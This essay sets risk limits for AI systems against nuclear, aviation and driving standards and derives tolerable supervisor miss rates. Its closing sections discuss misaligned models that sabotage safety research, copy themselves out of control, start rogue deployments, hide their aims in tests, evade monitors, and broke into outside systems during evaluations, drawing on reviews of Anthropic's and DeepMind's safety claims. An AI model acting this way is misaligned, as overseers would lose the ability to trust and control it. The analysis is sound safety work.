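The British limits date from HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), revised in 1992. HSE considers it intolerable for a large industrial plant to expose any member of the public to an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000. It considers a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 broadly acceptable and would not normally ask for costly improvements. A risk between the two is "tolerable", meaning people live with it for the benefits and expect the operator to keep reducing it where practicable.

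HSE derived these figures from risks that people already ran. About 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that large groups of workers ordinarily accepted, and HSE judged that the public should face at most a tenth of that. This limit of 1 in 10,000 happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the risk of dying from an electric shock at home. The figures are therefore reasonable evidence of what people would tolerate at the time, but they don't prove that people were right to tolerate it.

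The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) keeps both figures for accidents in its consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). Both figures refer to the risk to one individual. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) give them "per plant-year", which a reader could mistake for the chance that a plant kills anybody. If each of 10,000 neighbours faced a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of being killed by the plant, it would kill one of them a year on average, not one every 10,000 years.

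The upper limit is also not absolute. ONR's risk framework has no legal status, and an old plant above the limit may keep running if no practicable improvement is available in the short term and the operator has a plan to reduce the risk. However, ONR does not let operators justify a dangerous period only by averaging its risk over a longer time. The same rule would be sensible for an AI system whose first weeks in use are its most dangerous.

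A limit on individual risk is a poor guide when a system affects a great many people. An AI system that imposed a 1 in 1,000,000 annual risk of death on each of 60 million people would kill about 60 of them a year, even though each person's risk would be at the edge of broadly acceptable.

The limit also doesn't depend on whether deaths happen together. HSE therefore applies a separate criterion to industrial accidents that kill 50 or more people at once, and considers a plant intolerable if their estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. An accident that killed exactly 50 people at that frequency would cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year. A plant that exposed each of 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1 million annual risk of death would cause the same average, yet HSE would regard that risk as almost negligible. ONR is stricter about nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more people, including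 later deaths from radiation. Its upper limit is 1 in 100,000 a year, and it stops pressing for improvements only below 1 in 10 million.

### What the aviation figures measure

Two aviation figures, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour, differ by a factor of 10,000 because they measure different things.

The smaller probability comes from guidance for aircraft manufacturers by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), one in a billion is the upper limit for each catastrophic failure condition, meaning a failure of the aircraft's systems that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s:

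1. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
2. They estimated that 10% of these accidents came from system failures, which gave a limit of one in 10 million for all such failures together.
3. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one in a billion.

The figure rests on a rough estimate and a convenient round number. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. The FAA does not treat the figure as a target accident rate, and a calculation that meets it is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

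The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify pilots' errors, and no human pilot has ever had to show that they make a fatal mistake less than once in a billion hours. That figure therefore could not simply carry over to an AI system that replaced a pilot.

One in 100,000 is the FAA's upper limit for each "major" failure condition, such as one that significantly increases the crew's workload and may injure passengers. By coincidence, it is close to the rate of fatal accidents in American general aviation, which is mostly private flying in small aircraft. The FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) gives an estimate of 0.68 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours for the 2024 fiscal year. GAJSC (2026), a joint safety committee of government and industry, reports 0.52 for the 2026 fiscal year as of 24 August. These rates count actual accidents from all causes, including pilots' mistakes,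 whereas the FAA's limit applies to the probability of one kind of equipment failure, which usually kills nobody.

### Costs, benefits and ruin

British law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE interprets this as weighing costs against benefits with a deliberate bias towards safety, so a company may refuse a precaution only if it costs grossly more than the harm it would prevent. Suppose additional supervision costs €3 million a year and prevents one death, and the regulator values preventing a death at €2 million. If costs and benefits were weighed equally, the company could refuse the supervision, but ALARP would probably require it. If the supervision cost €40 million, the company could refuse. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find the principle vague, and it is unclear at what cost between €3 million and €40 million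 the duty ends.

Weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person. If a system saved a million people €100 each per year but killed ten of the 1,000 people living nearby every year, the annual benefit would be €100 million and the deaths would count as €20 million. The system would pass, although each neighbour had a 1 in 100 chance of dying every year. HSE avoids this by applying its limit on individual risk first.

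The method also needs harms that someone can measure and price. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends cost-benefit analysis for risks to life, but also tells officials to find out what concerns the public. Some of these concerns could be included in the calculation. According to HSE's *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, people fear death from some causes considerably more than from others, so a regulator could put a higher value on preventing those deaths.

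Cost-benefit analysis can become almost useless for catastrophes. If a disaster would cost €10 trillion, an annual probability of 1 in 1,000,000 gives an expected loss of €10 million a year, and a probability of 1 in 1,000 gives €10 billion. When experts can't tell which probability is closer to the truth, the analysis may support almost any decision. Ziosi and colleagues consider it poorly suited to such uncertain, safety-critical choices.

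A precautionary rule avoids the calculation by treating some outcomes as too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are. HSE accepts that society regards certain consequences this way. Society can't recover from an irreversible harm, so even a small chance of it matters as the risk accumulates over the years. A 1 in 1,000 annual chance comes to nearly 10% over a century.

Taken literally, the rule would forbid almost every activity, because none has zero risk. ONR has a more workable version, under which operators should show that accidents with a large or early release of radioactivity are "practically eliminated", meaning either physically impossible or extremely unlikely with a high degree of confidence. A low calculated frequency is not enough without several independent barriers. The FAA similarly requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and generally makes no exception for improbable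 failures. The equivalent for an AI system that could cause irreversible harm would be that no single mistake missed by any one supervisor is enough to cause that harm.

The precautionary rule works badly when refusing is also dangerous. Suppose an AI system might detect the start of a deadly pandemic but might also release dangerous information. Forbidding the system avoids one possible catastrophe but makes another more likely. The rule doesn't settle such a case, so someone has to compare the probabilities.

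### Comparing a system with a competent human

"No worse than a human" is an attractive criterion because people already live with human mistakes. But the 2022 essay *Humans are very reliable agents* uses rough estimates to argue that people are very good at avoiding fatal ones. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. If they make 100 decisions per mile that could kill someone, they get one in 10 billion fatally wrong. Cosmetic surgery kills about one healthy patient in 300,000. If each operation has 200 chances to make a deadly mistake, about one chance in 60 million results in a death.

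The essay compares this with a text generator from an AI safety laboratory that failed about once in 33,000 attempts. The model is long out of date, but the difficulty remains. A system that answers 99.9% of benchmark questions correctly may be superhuman by that measure and still be far less reliable than an ordinary driver is at avoiding fatal crashes.

The estimates depend on a guess about the number of decisions. If drivers made one potentially fatal decision per mile instead of 100, their failure rate would be one in 100 million. Deaths per mile are a better basis for comparison because they don't require counting decisions, but showing that a system matches such a low rate takes a lot of evidence.

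Several commenters on the essay point out that people err all the time but usually notice and recover, and that roads, machines and working procedures have developed around human errors. The low death rate in the estimates is therefore the result of people and their safeguards together, and does not mean that people seldom make mistakes. A fair comparison would be with an AI system and its own safeguards, including its supervisors. Safeguards designed for people may not help with an AI system's mistakes. For example, a crash barrier helps when a tired driver drifts off the road, but not when a car brakes for no reason.

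It also matters which human drivers the system is compared with. Drunk and exhausted drivers cause more than their share of deaths, so the average driver is more dangerous than a typical one. One commenter would compare driverless cars with an alert, rested driver, and another with the people they replace. The second comparison is better for estimating how many lives a system saves. If driverless taxis replace only taxi drivers, they replace mostly sober people. If they also replace trips that drunk people would have driven themselves, they can save lives without being as good as an alert driver.

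Even a correctly measured average failure rate can hide an unacceptable risk to a small group. Suppose that human drivers kill eight people a year in a town of 100,000, spread evenly over the population. Driverless cars would kill four: two in accidents that nobody could have avoided, and two wheelchair users whom the cars failed to recognise although any human driver would have seen them. The cars would halve the number of deaths, but if the town has 1,000 wheelchair users, their annual risk would rise from about 1 in 12,500 to about 1 in 500, some 20 times HSE's limit on individual risk for the public.

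A supervisor who could recognise wheelchair users and stop the car in time would remove this conflict. The cars would then kill two people a year and be safer than human drivers for everyone. The supervised system is therefore the right one to compare with human drivers, if supervision at that speed is feasible.

### Whether an elementary mistake makes a death worse

The two wheelchair users died because of mistakes that an amateur could have recognised. There are several reasons to think this makes their deaths worse than the two that were unavoidable.

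One reason is blame, since a company whose mistake any layperson could have seen probably failed to take a simple precaution. For example, gas accidents killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the British public a year in the late 1990s, which is below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were saving money by skipping simple safety checks on their tenants' heating.

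Whether a failure rate is acceptable also depends on how the failures affect trust. An absurd mistake gives people reason to suspect hidden weaknesses, and they may stop using a system that would have saved lives. This does harm even if their suspicion is wrong.

The acceptable failure rate also depends on who bears the risk. Pedestrians don't choose to share the road with driverless cars, and they can't easily protect themselves against mistakes that no human driver would make. Most people know to keep away from a car that is weaving, but they have no experience with one that detects other things well and fails to detect a wheelchair. HSE observes that people demand much lower risk when others impose it on them.

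However, a fatal mistake that was unavoidable harms the victims and their families just as much as an elementary one. Giving elementary mistakes extra weight can also lead to more deaths. If each death from an elementary mistake in the example counts as k ordinary deaths, the driverless cars score 2 + 2k and the human drivers score 8. With k above 3, the town would keep its human drivers, and four more people would die every year than with driverless cars.

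People also cause many deaths through mistakes that any amateur would recognise, such as driving drunk or reading a message at the wheel. These mistakes are avoidable, but they shock people less because they are familiar. An AI system that never drives drunk gets little credit for the accidents it avoids, because nobody sees them.

The gas example suggests how to reconcile the two sides. HSE made landlords carry out the checks, rather than banning gas or giving it up for a heating method that killed more people. Similarly, if an elementary mistake causes a death, there is a strong case for requiring a cheap check that would have prevented it, and for holding the company responsible if it knew of the weakness and did nothing. But the death is a poor reason to return to people whose mistakes kill more. If no check is possible, the system may still be acceptable because of the lives it saves,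 as long as it does not expose a particular group to an intolerable risk.

### Capability thresholds in place of risk limits

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, mostly use a different kind of rule, called a capability threshold. A capability threshold is an ability that requires stronger safeguards once a model has it. For example, a company might restrict access to a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. At least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). These frameworks typically contain capability thresholds, and they focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously.

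Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, whereas a capability threshold describes what a model can do. For example, a company might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. A model's risk can differ widely from what its capabilities alone suggest, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it and how well society can defend itself.

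Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. A limit on risk concerns the harm that society cares about, and it can use the same units for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a company does not spend heavily on one and neglect the other. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a company that must stay below a limit has an incentive to produce low estimates.

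They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a successful biological attack, and two groups a year attempt one. Without safeguards, the most the model may add to each group's chance of success is 0.05 percentage points. If safeguards keep 95% of such groups from using the model for this purpose, the limit rises to one percentage point for those that get through. The company would then look for the test results that correspond to this increase and make them its capability threshold. Nobody knows well how many groups would try, and if there were ten instead of two, the permitted increase would be only a fifth as large.

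Developers often leave out these steps. Ziosi and colleagues report that frameworks tend to establish that a capability could cause harm without estimating how likely the harm is. Some developers halt development or release when a model reaches a threshold, while others apply particular security measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that frameworks differ in how large a buffer they leave between test results and a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that developers state the maximum risk they accept and include a safety margin, since dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a margin, but Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often omit one.

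Capability thresholds are designed to detect dangerous skills, so they are especially unsuitable for elementary mistakes, such as overlooking a wheelchair, where the danger comes from lacking a skill. A model could stay below every threshold in its developer's framework and still make such mistakes far too often for the job a customer gives it.

### The dispute over marginal risk

Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds over some baseline. A good argument for this is that if criminals can already get the same help from other models or a library, withholding one more model prevents little harm and deprives everyone else of its benefits.

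European transport regulation uses a similar comparison called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". It requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the state of the art. AI developers, however, use different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues list human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models, so a company could choose whichever baseline makes its model look safest.

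A moving baseline is a more serious problem. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the one before, the risk after ten releases can reach 2.6 times its original level, even though every model passed. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. The drift gets worse if companies use one another as baselines, because each can cite another's latest release to justify its own. GAMAB doesn't allow this drift if regulators apply it strictly, since it permits no increase at any step.

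Marginal risk is still the right measure of what one release changes. But it doesn't show whether the total risk is acceptable, so a developer also needs a fixed baseline or an absolute limit. The total should also cover different kinds of risk. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers mostly judge each risk separately and leave it unclear whether several tolerable risks are intolerable together.

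### Who can set the figure

A company can decide for itself how many spoiled documents to tolerate if it bears the loss, but it has much less right to decide how many strangers its system may kill, because they bear the risk while it receives the profits. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds now, but consider regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define them. In aviation, for example, the FAA sets the thresholds, and manufacturers must show that their aircraft meet them.

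Regulators need a mandate too. Experts can estimate a risk, but the estimate doesn't determine how to weigh harms against benefits, how much a precaution may cost or how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. HSE argued that the people who have to bear the risk should make the final judgement, through public discussion and representative institutions, with the best available technical advice.

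The British nuclear figures came from roughly this process. In 1986, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. HSE did so in 1988 and published the comments it received. A second inquiry, into a station at Hinkley Point, then examined the guidelines. Its head, Michael Barnes, proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industrial plants in general but adopted Barnes's figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations.

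AI regulators could use a similar process for systems that operate within one country. It is less clear who could set a limit for a model whose failure might kill people all over the world. A national regulator represents only its own citizens, so most of the people at risk would have no say in the decision.

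## Tolerable miss rates in four risk settings

A limit on harm also sets a limit on how many mistakes a supervisor may miss. A system that makes n decisions a year with a mistake rate of p makes n × p harmful mistakes on average, and its supervisor lets through a share m of them. If at most T harmful events a year are tolerable, then

m ≤ T / (n × p)

Suppose a payment system makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, of which 1 in 10,000 is a harmful mistake (p), and its owner tolerates one harmful event a year. The system makes 100 harmful mistakes a year and the supervisor may miss one of them, so the miss rate m can be at most 1%.

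A system that controls a dangerous process might make only 10,000 decisions a year, with p = 1 in 100,000 and T = 1 in 10,000. It makes a harmful mistake about once in ten years, and its supervisor may miss at most 0.1% of such mistakes. That is a tenth of the miss rate allowed for payments, even though this system errs far less often, because the limit is 10,000 times stricter.

If T/(n × p) is 1 or more, the system meets the limit without a supervisor. Because T is an average, setting it to 1 still leaves a 63% chance of at least one harmful event in a given year and a 26% chance of two or more, assuming mistakes are independent. An owner who wants a 95% chance of no harmful events in a year would have to set T at about 0.05, which lowers the tolerable miss rate for payments from 1% to 0.05%.

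### Substitutes for a better supervisor

Few supervisors come close to a miss rate of 1%. Programmers missed 61% of the silent defects in an AI agent's code, the best AI reviewer of physics solutions missed 27% of the flawed ones, and AI-supported breast screening in Sweden missed about 20% of cancers. A supervisor who misses 20% of mistakes reduces their number to a fifth. The dangerous process needs a reduction to a thousandth, so the rest has to come from the other terms in the formula.

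| Change to the payment system | Tolerable miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| One tenth of the mistake rate | 10% |
| One tenth of the decisions | 10% |
| Both | 100%, so no supervisor is needed |

Reducing the damage per mistake has the same effect if the limit is on total harm instead of the number of events. With a limit of D a year and an average harm L per missed mistake, the condition is m ≤ D/(n × p × L). If the owner tolerates losses of €100,000 a year and each missed mistake costs €100,000, m may again be at most 1%. Capping the loss from each mistake at €10,000 raises this to 10%. The cap should cover all the losses one mistake can cause, because a limit on single payments does little if one mistake can lead to ten of them.

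Lowering p may raise m and undo part of the gain, because people tend to miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rarer. Reducing n helps only if whoever takes over the other decisions makes them at least as well.

The table gives rough ranges for four settings, based on assumed mistake rates and limits. An organisation that has its own figures should use them instead.

| Setting | Harm of a missed mistake | Reversible? | Known rates | Tolerable miss rate |
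|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work and software | Rework or lost money | Usually | Programmers missed 61% of silent defects | 15% to 100% |
| Automatic reports on normal chest X-rays | Late diagnosis, occasionally death | Sometimes | Radiologists' reports missed 13% of abnormal X-rays | 10% to 50%, or 100% if the AI reports only the clearest cases |
| Automated driving | Injury or death | No | Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles | 1% to 10% for an automatic supervisor in the car |
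| Catastrophe | Mass death or lasting loss of control | No | No reliable rate | 0.1% or less, and never as the only barrier |

### Office work and software

For much office work, the tolerable miss rate is 100%. If a system drafts a million documents a year and spoils one in 1,000, redoing the spoiled ones at €50 each costs €50,000. Checking every document at ten cents each would cost €100,000, twice as much as the mistakes.

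Lending decisions are more expensive to get wrong. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, model how failures of an AI system become losses:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average size of the harm. These correspond closely to p, m and L. Under their assumptions, P(H | F, A) equals the probability that the faulty decision is carried out. A firm can therefore estimate this probability from how quickly it detects failures and whether anyone can override them.

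The example is a lender that uses an AI system to decide 1,000 loan applications a month. The system fails in 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000 in fines, legal costs and reputational damage. All the figures are illustrative assumptions.

| | Almost fully automated | With human review |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures that cause harm | 85% | 15% |
| Harmful failures a month | 25.5 | 4.5 |
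| Expected loss a month | $1,275,000 | $225,000 |

If review costs $100,000 a month, it saves the lender $950,000 net. The assumption that reviewers stop 85% of failures is optimistic, particularly since they look only at approvals above $10,000 and would have to make up for every failure below that amount. But the case for review doesn't depend on it. Reviewers who let through 61% of failures, like the programmers, would still save $260,000 a month after their own cost, and review pays as long as they let through less than about 78%. (The model leaves out false alarms, such as good loans that reviewers wrongly refuse.)

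A lender might also want to limit the number of harmful failures. If it tolerates five a month, the formula gives a tolerable miss rate of 5/30, or about 17%. The assumed reviewers would just meet this limit, but the programmers would not. Without any review, the lender could get the same expected loss as with the assumed reviewers by reducing the failure rate from 3% to about 0.5%.

Srivastava and Sah conclude that highly automated firms should move spending from accuracy to oversight. This follows if the first dollar spent on oversight achieves more than another dollar spent on accuracy, which is plausible for a firm with hardly any oversight. It doesn't follow from the multiplication alone, because a high miss rate also makes every improvement in accuracy more valuable.

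A software error is fully reversible only until the software acts on the world. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software with a configuration error that reactivated old code. The firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes, which nearly exhausted its capital. An automatic halt after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $49 million if the losses built up at a steady rate. An unusual volume of orders or losses could trigger such a halt before anyone identified the error.

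### Automatic reports on normal chest X-rays

Some AI systems classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, report the normal ones without a radiologist, and send the rest to a radiologist. The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for such a system, ChestLink, in 2022. The system makes a mistake when it reports an abnormal X-ray as normal. If it misses a small tumour, a doctor may find it on a later scan while it is still treatable, but a missed collapsed lung can kill within hours.

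*Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner et al., 2024) tested a commercial AI tool on chest X-rays of 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists judged 1,231 of them abnormal and 730 normal. The researchers set the tool to different levels of caution. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Abnormal X-rays the tool catches | Normal X-rays it could report alone | Abnormal X-rays it would report as normal | Share of its reports that are wrong |
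|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 of 730 | about 1 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 344 of 730 | about 12 | 3% |
| 98% | 385 of 730 | about 25 | 6% |

In their original reports, the radiologists had caught 87.2% of the abnormal X-rays, and 14 of their roughly 158 misses were critical. When the researchers set the tool to catch at least 95.4% of them, it made no more critical misses than the radiologists had.

The comparison makes automatic reporting look somewhat safer than it is. The tool takes over only the X-rays it classifies as normal, and radiologists still read the rest and miss some of those. The tool's misses therefore add to theirs, except on X-rays a radiologist would have missed anyway. At the 99% setting, the tool could add up to 12 misses to the existing 158. To compensate, radiologists would have to lower their own miss rate from 12.8% to about 12.0%, which they might manage if they spent the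 saved time on the remaining X-rays.

A hospital group that takes 100,000 similar X-rays a year would let the tool report about 18,000 at the 99% setting, and about 600 of these reports would be wrong. If one in ten of these errors is critical, roughly the proportion among the radiologists' own misses, the tool would make 60 critical errors a year. The radiologists' reports would contain about 700 critical errors. Tolerating 6 more would increase that number by less than 1%, and tolerating 30 more by about 4%. Under the formula, a second check of the automatic reports could then miss between 10% and 50% of their critical errors.

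The doctor who ordered the X-ray can check the tool's report without rereading the image. The doctor has examined the patient, so they have evidence that the tool lacks and can question a normal report that doesn't fit the symptoms. This works less well for an early tumour with no symptoms.

The group could instead choose the 99.9% setting, which leaves about six critical errors a year under the same assumption. This would meet the stricter limit without a second check, but the tool could report only about half as many X-rays alone. These estimates could be far off elsewhere, because the Danish patients had a median age of 72 and most of their X-rays were abnormal. Critical errors at the strictest setting are also too rare to measure well in a sample of this size.

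### Automated driving

Human drivers in the US have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis covers that distance every year, and the regulator wants half the human rate, so T = 0.5 fatal crashes a year. If the driving program on its own would cause a fatal crash every 10 million miles, the fleet would have ten a year, and a supervisor could miss at most 5% of the mistakes that would cause them. The limit would be 1% if the unsupervised program caused a fatal crash every 2 million miles, and 10% if it caused one every 20 million.

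Remote staff can't meet such a limit for most dangerous mistakes, because a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian may hit her within a second or two. If nine in ten potentially fatal mistakes happen that fast, remote staff who catch every slower one still have a miss rate of 90%. Fast mistakes need a supervisor in the car, such as a separate program that brakes when a collision is imminent. This program should use different sensors or methods from the main driving program, because otherwise both may overlook the same pedestrian.

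Remote staff can help when the car has time to wait. At Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, they answer queries that a car sends when its software is uncertain how to proceed, but they don't steer it. This arrangement depends on the software detecting that it needs help. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A bystander would have known not to move the car, and since it had already stopped, it could have waited for a person to decide what to do. A fixed rule that a car must not move after a collision until a person has looked at the scene would have little downside, although it would occasionally leave a car blocking traffic.

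Real crash data measure the car together with its safeguards. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates* (Kusano et al., 2025), written mostly by Waymo employees, covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. It reports that the company's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. The data show that the combination of p and m was good, which is what matters to other road users, but not how much the supervisors contributed. The data are also too limited to show much about deaths alone, since human drivers would have had fewer than one fatal crash over that distance at the national average rate.

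Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety target without a number. It requires the principles for authorising vehicles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is stricter than matching the average driver. If careful drivers have half as many fatal crashes per mile as the average driver, the target is the T = 0.5 used above.

### Why averages mislead about catastrophes

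In the example of the dangerous process, a tolerable catastrophe frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year led to a tolerable miss rate of 0.1%. But a supervisor with a miss rate of 0.1% in tests may leave a much larger risk, for several reasons.

A bank that sees 100 fraudulent payments a year soon learns how many its supervisor misses and can make changes. Nobody can learn this way from a catastrophe that happens only once. Even afterwards, one event is little evidence of how likely it was. Srivastava and Sah set Knight Capital's loss of $440 million equal to P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million and infer that the installation had a 98% chance of failing. But the formula gives the average loss over many installations, and a firm with a 1% chance of failure would have lost just as much if its installation failed.

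Uncertainty about the miss rate therefore matters more than the best estimate. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a supervisor misses 0.1% of dangerous mistakes, and a 10% chance that it has an undiscovered blind spot and misses half of them. Its expected miss rate is about 5%. With one dangerous mistake every ten years, the chance of a catastrophe is then about 1 in 200 a year, some 50 times the limit. Almost all of this risk comes from the possible blind spot, so lowering the 0.1% figure to 0.05% would barely reduce it.

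An opponent can also look for the mistakes that the supervisor misses. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of getting past the supervisor, 1,000 attempts give the opponent a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An opponent who learns from failures will do better, as KataGo's attackers did. The opponent could be the supervised system itself if it pursues an aim its developers would reject and can predict what the supervisor will notice.

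Finally, thousands of copies of a model can share one flaw. Suppose each of 10,000 copies has a 1 in 1,000,000 annual chance of a serious failure. The average is one failure per century, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, they will almost always happen one at a time, and the supervisors can deal with them. If they all come from the same flaw, there will almost certainly be none in any given century, but there is a small chance that all 10,000 copies fail together, which could overwhelm every safeguard at once.

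Such systems therefore need a miss rate of 0.1% or less, but that alone is not enough. Restricting what they can reach, and ensuring that no single action can cause the catastrophe, would protect people even if the estimate of m is badly wrong.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI developers have begun to publish arguments that their models pose a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of mid-July, including some unreleased ones. One part concerns misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts on aims or reasoning that a well-informed person would find clearly objectionable. A misaligned model could, for example, sabotage safety research, plant hidden weaknesses in code or copy itself out of the company's control.

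Anthropic's argument has the same structure as the formula for residual risk. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic divides each risk into the probability that misalignment occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. It then argues that the models probably can't do much covertly, that severe misalignment across many situations would probably have shown up, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from any misalignment that still occurs. Anthropic treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. Its claims would support a risk rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it is uncertain about them.

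METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They consider the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

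How long a low rating lasts depends on why the risk is low. Suppose 1% of a model's sabotage attempts would succeed if unmonitored, and monitoring misses half of those that would succeed. An attempt then has a 0.5% chance of success. If half of the next model's attempts would succeed unmonitored, the chance rises to 25% under the same monitoring. Risk that is low because of limited capabilities can therefore rise sharply with one new model, whereas a very low miss rate would still offer some protection, at least until the model learned to evade the supervisor.

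There are signs that limited capability is becoming a weaker reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the July models' catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. An earlier study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), found that agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people knowing. Such a deployment would be far from a catastrophe, but it would be a step towards several of the dangers in Anthropic's report.

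Anthropic's claims also partly depend on one another. According to thezvi, the company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if it were wrong that the models lack strong covert capabilities. A model with such capabilities could hide its aims in tests and evade monitoring, so several safeguards could fail at once. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) objected that models may notice when they are being tested, which weakens the evidence from alignment tests.

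The evidence about monitoring is mixed. thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice dangerous behaviour, because the company learned of its models' break-ins into outside systems only when it searched old records. Its first search missed one break-in, which came to light when Anthropic was assembling records to share with METR. In its October stock market filing, Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. The break-ins happened in evaluations that an outside partner had built, so they are imperfect evidence of how well Anthropic monitors its own agents' daily work.

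Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. For its November review, METR had a lot of other non-public data.

Neither the rating nor the October review covers elementary mistakes. thezvi points out that Anthropic's misalignment scenario excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. A well-meaning agent could still do great harm by deleting the wrong safety system, and a low risk of deliberate sabotage is no evidence against this risk.

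### The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined it. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the work, with little involvement from the company. The argument runs as follows:

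1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly in tests of these abilities.
3. It therefore could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

The claim about stealth depends on human supervision. Google DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues find this baseline "asserted, not demonstrated". Google DeepMind promises examples and an analysis of threats to support it, but the safety case contains little more than a short paragraph. It doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or how they would shut it down, so nobody could estimate a miss rate from it.

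The reviewers offer counterexamples in which ordinary oversight failed. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. That exceeds the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. Another counterexample, Knight Capital's trading loss, falls below it.

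These examples are enough to refute the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, though they don't show how often oversight fails. They were accidents, whereas the safety case concerns a model that causes harm on purpose. That difference matters somewhat, because a saboteur must also avoid suspicion beforehand. But if a faulty update can pass review when its author isn't hiding anything, a saboteur may need only to submit one that looks like an honest mistake.

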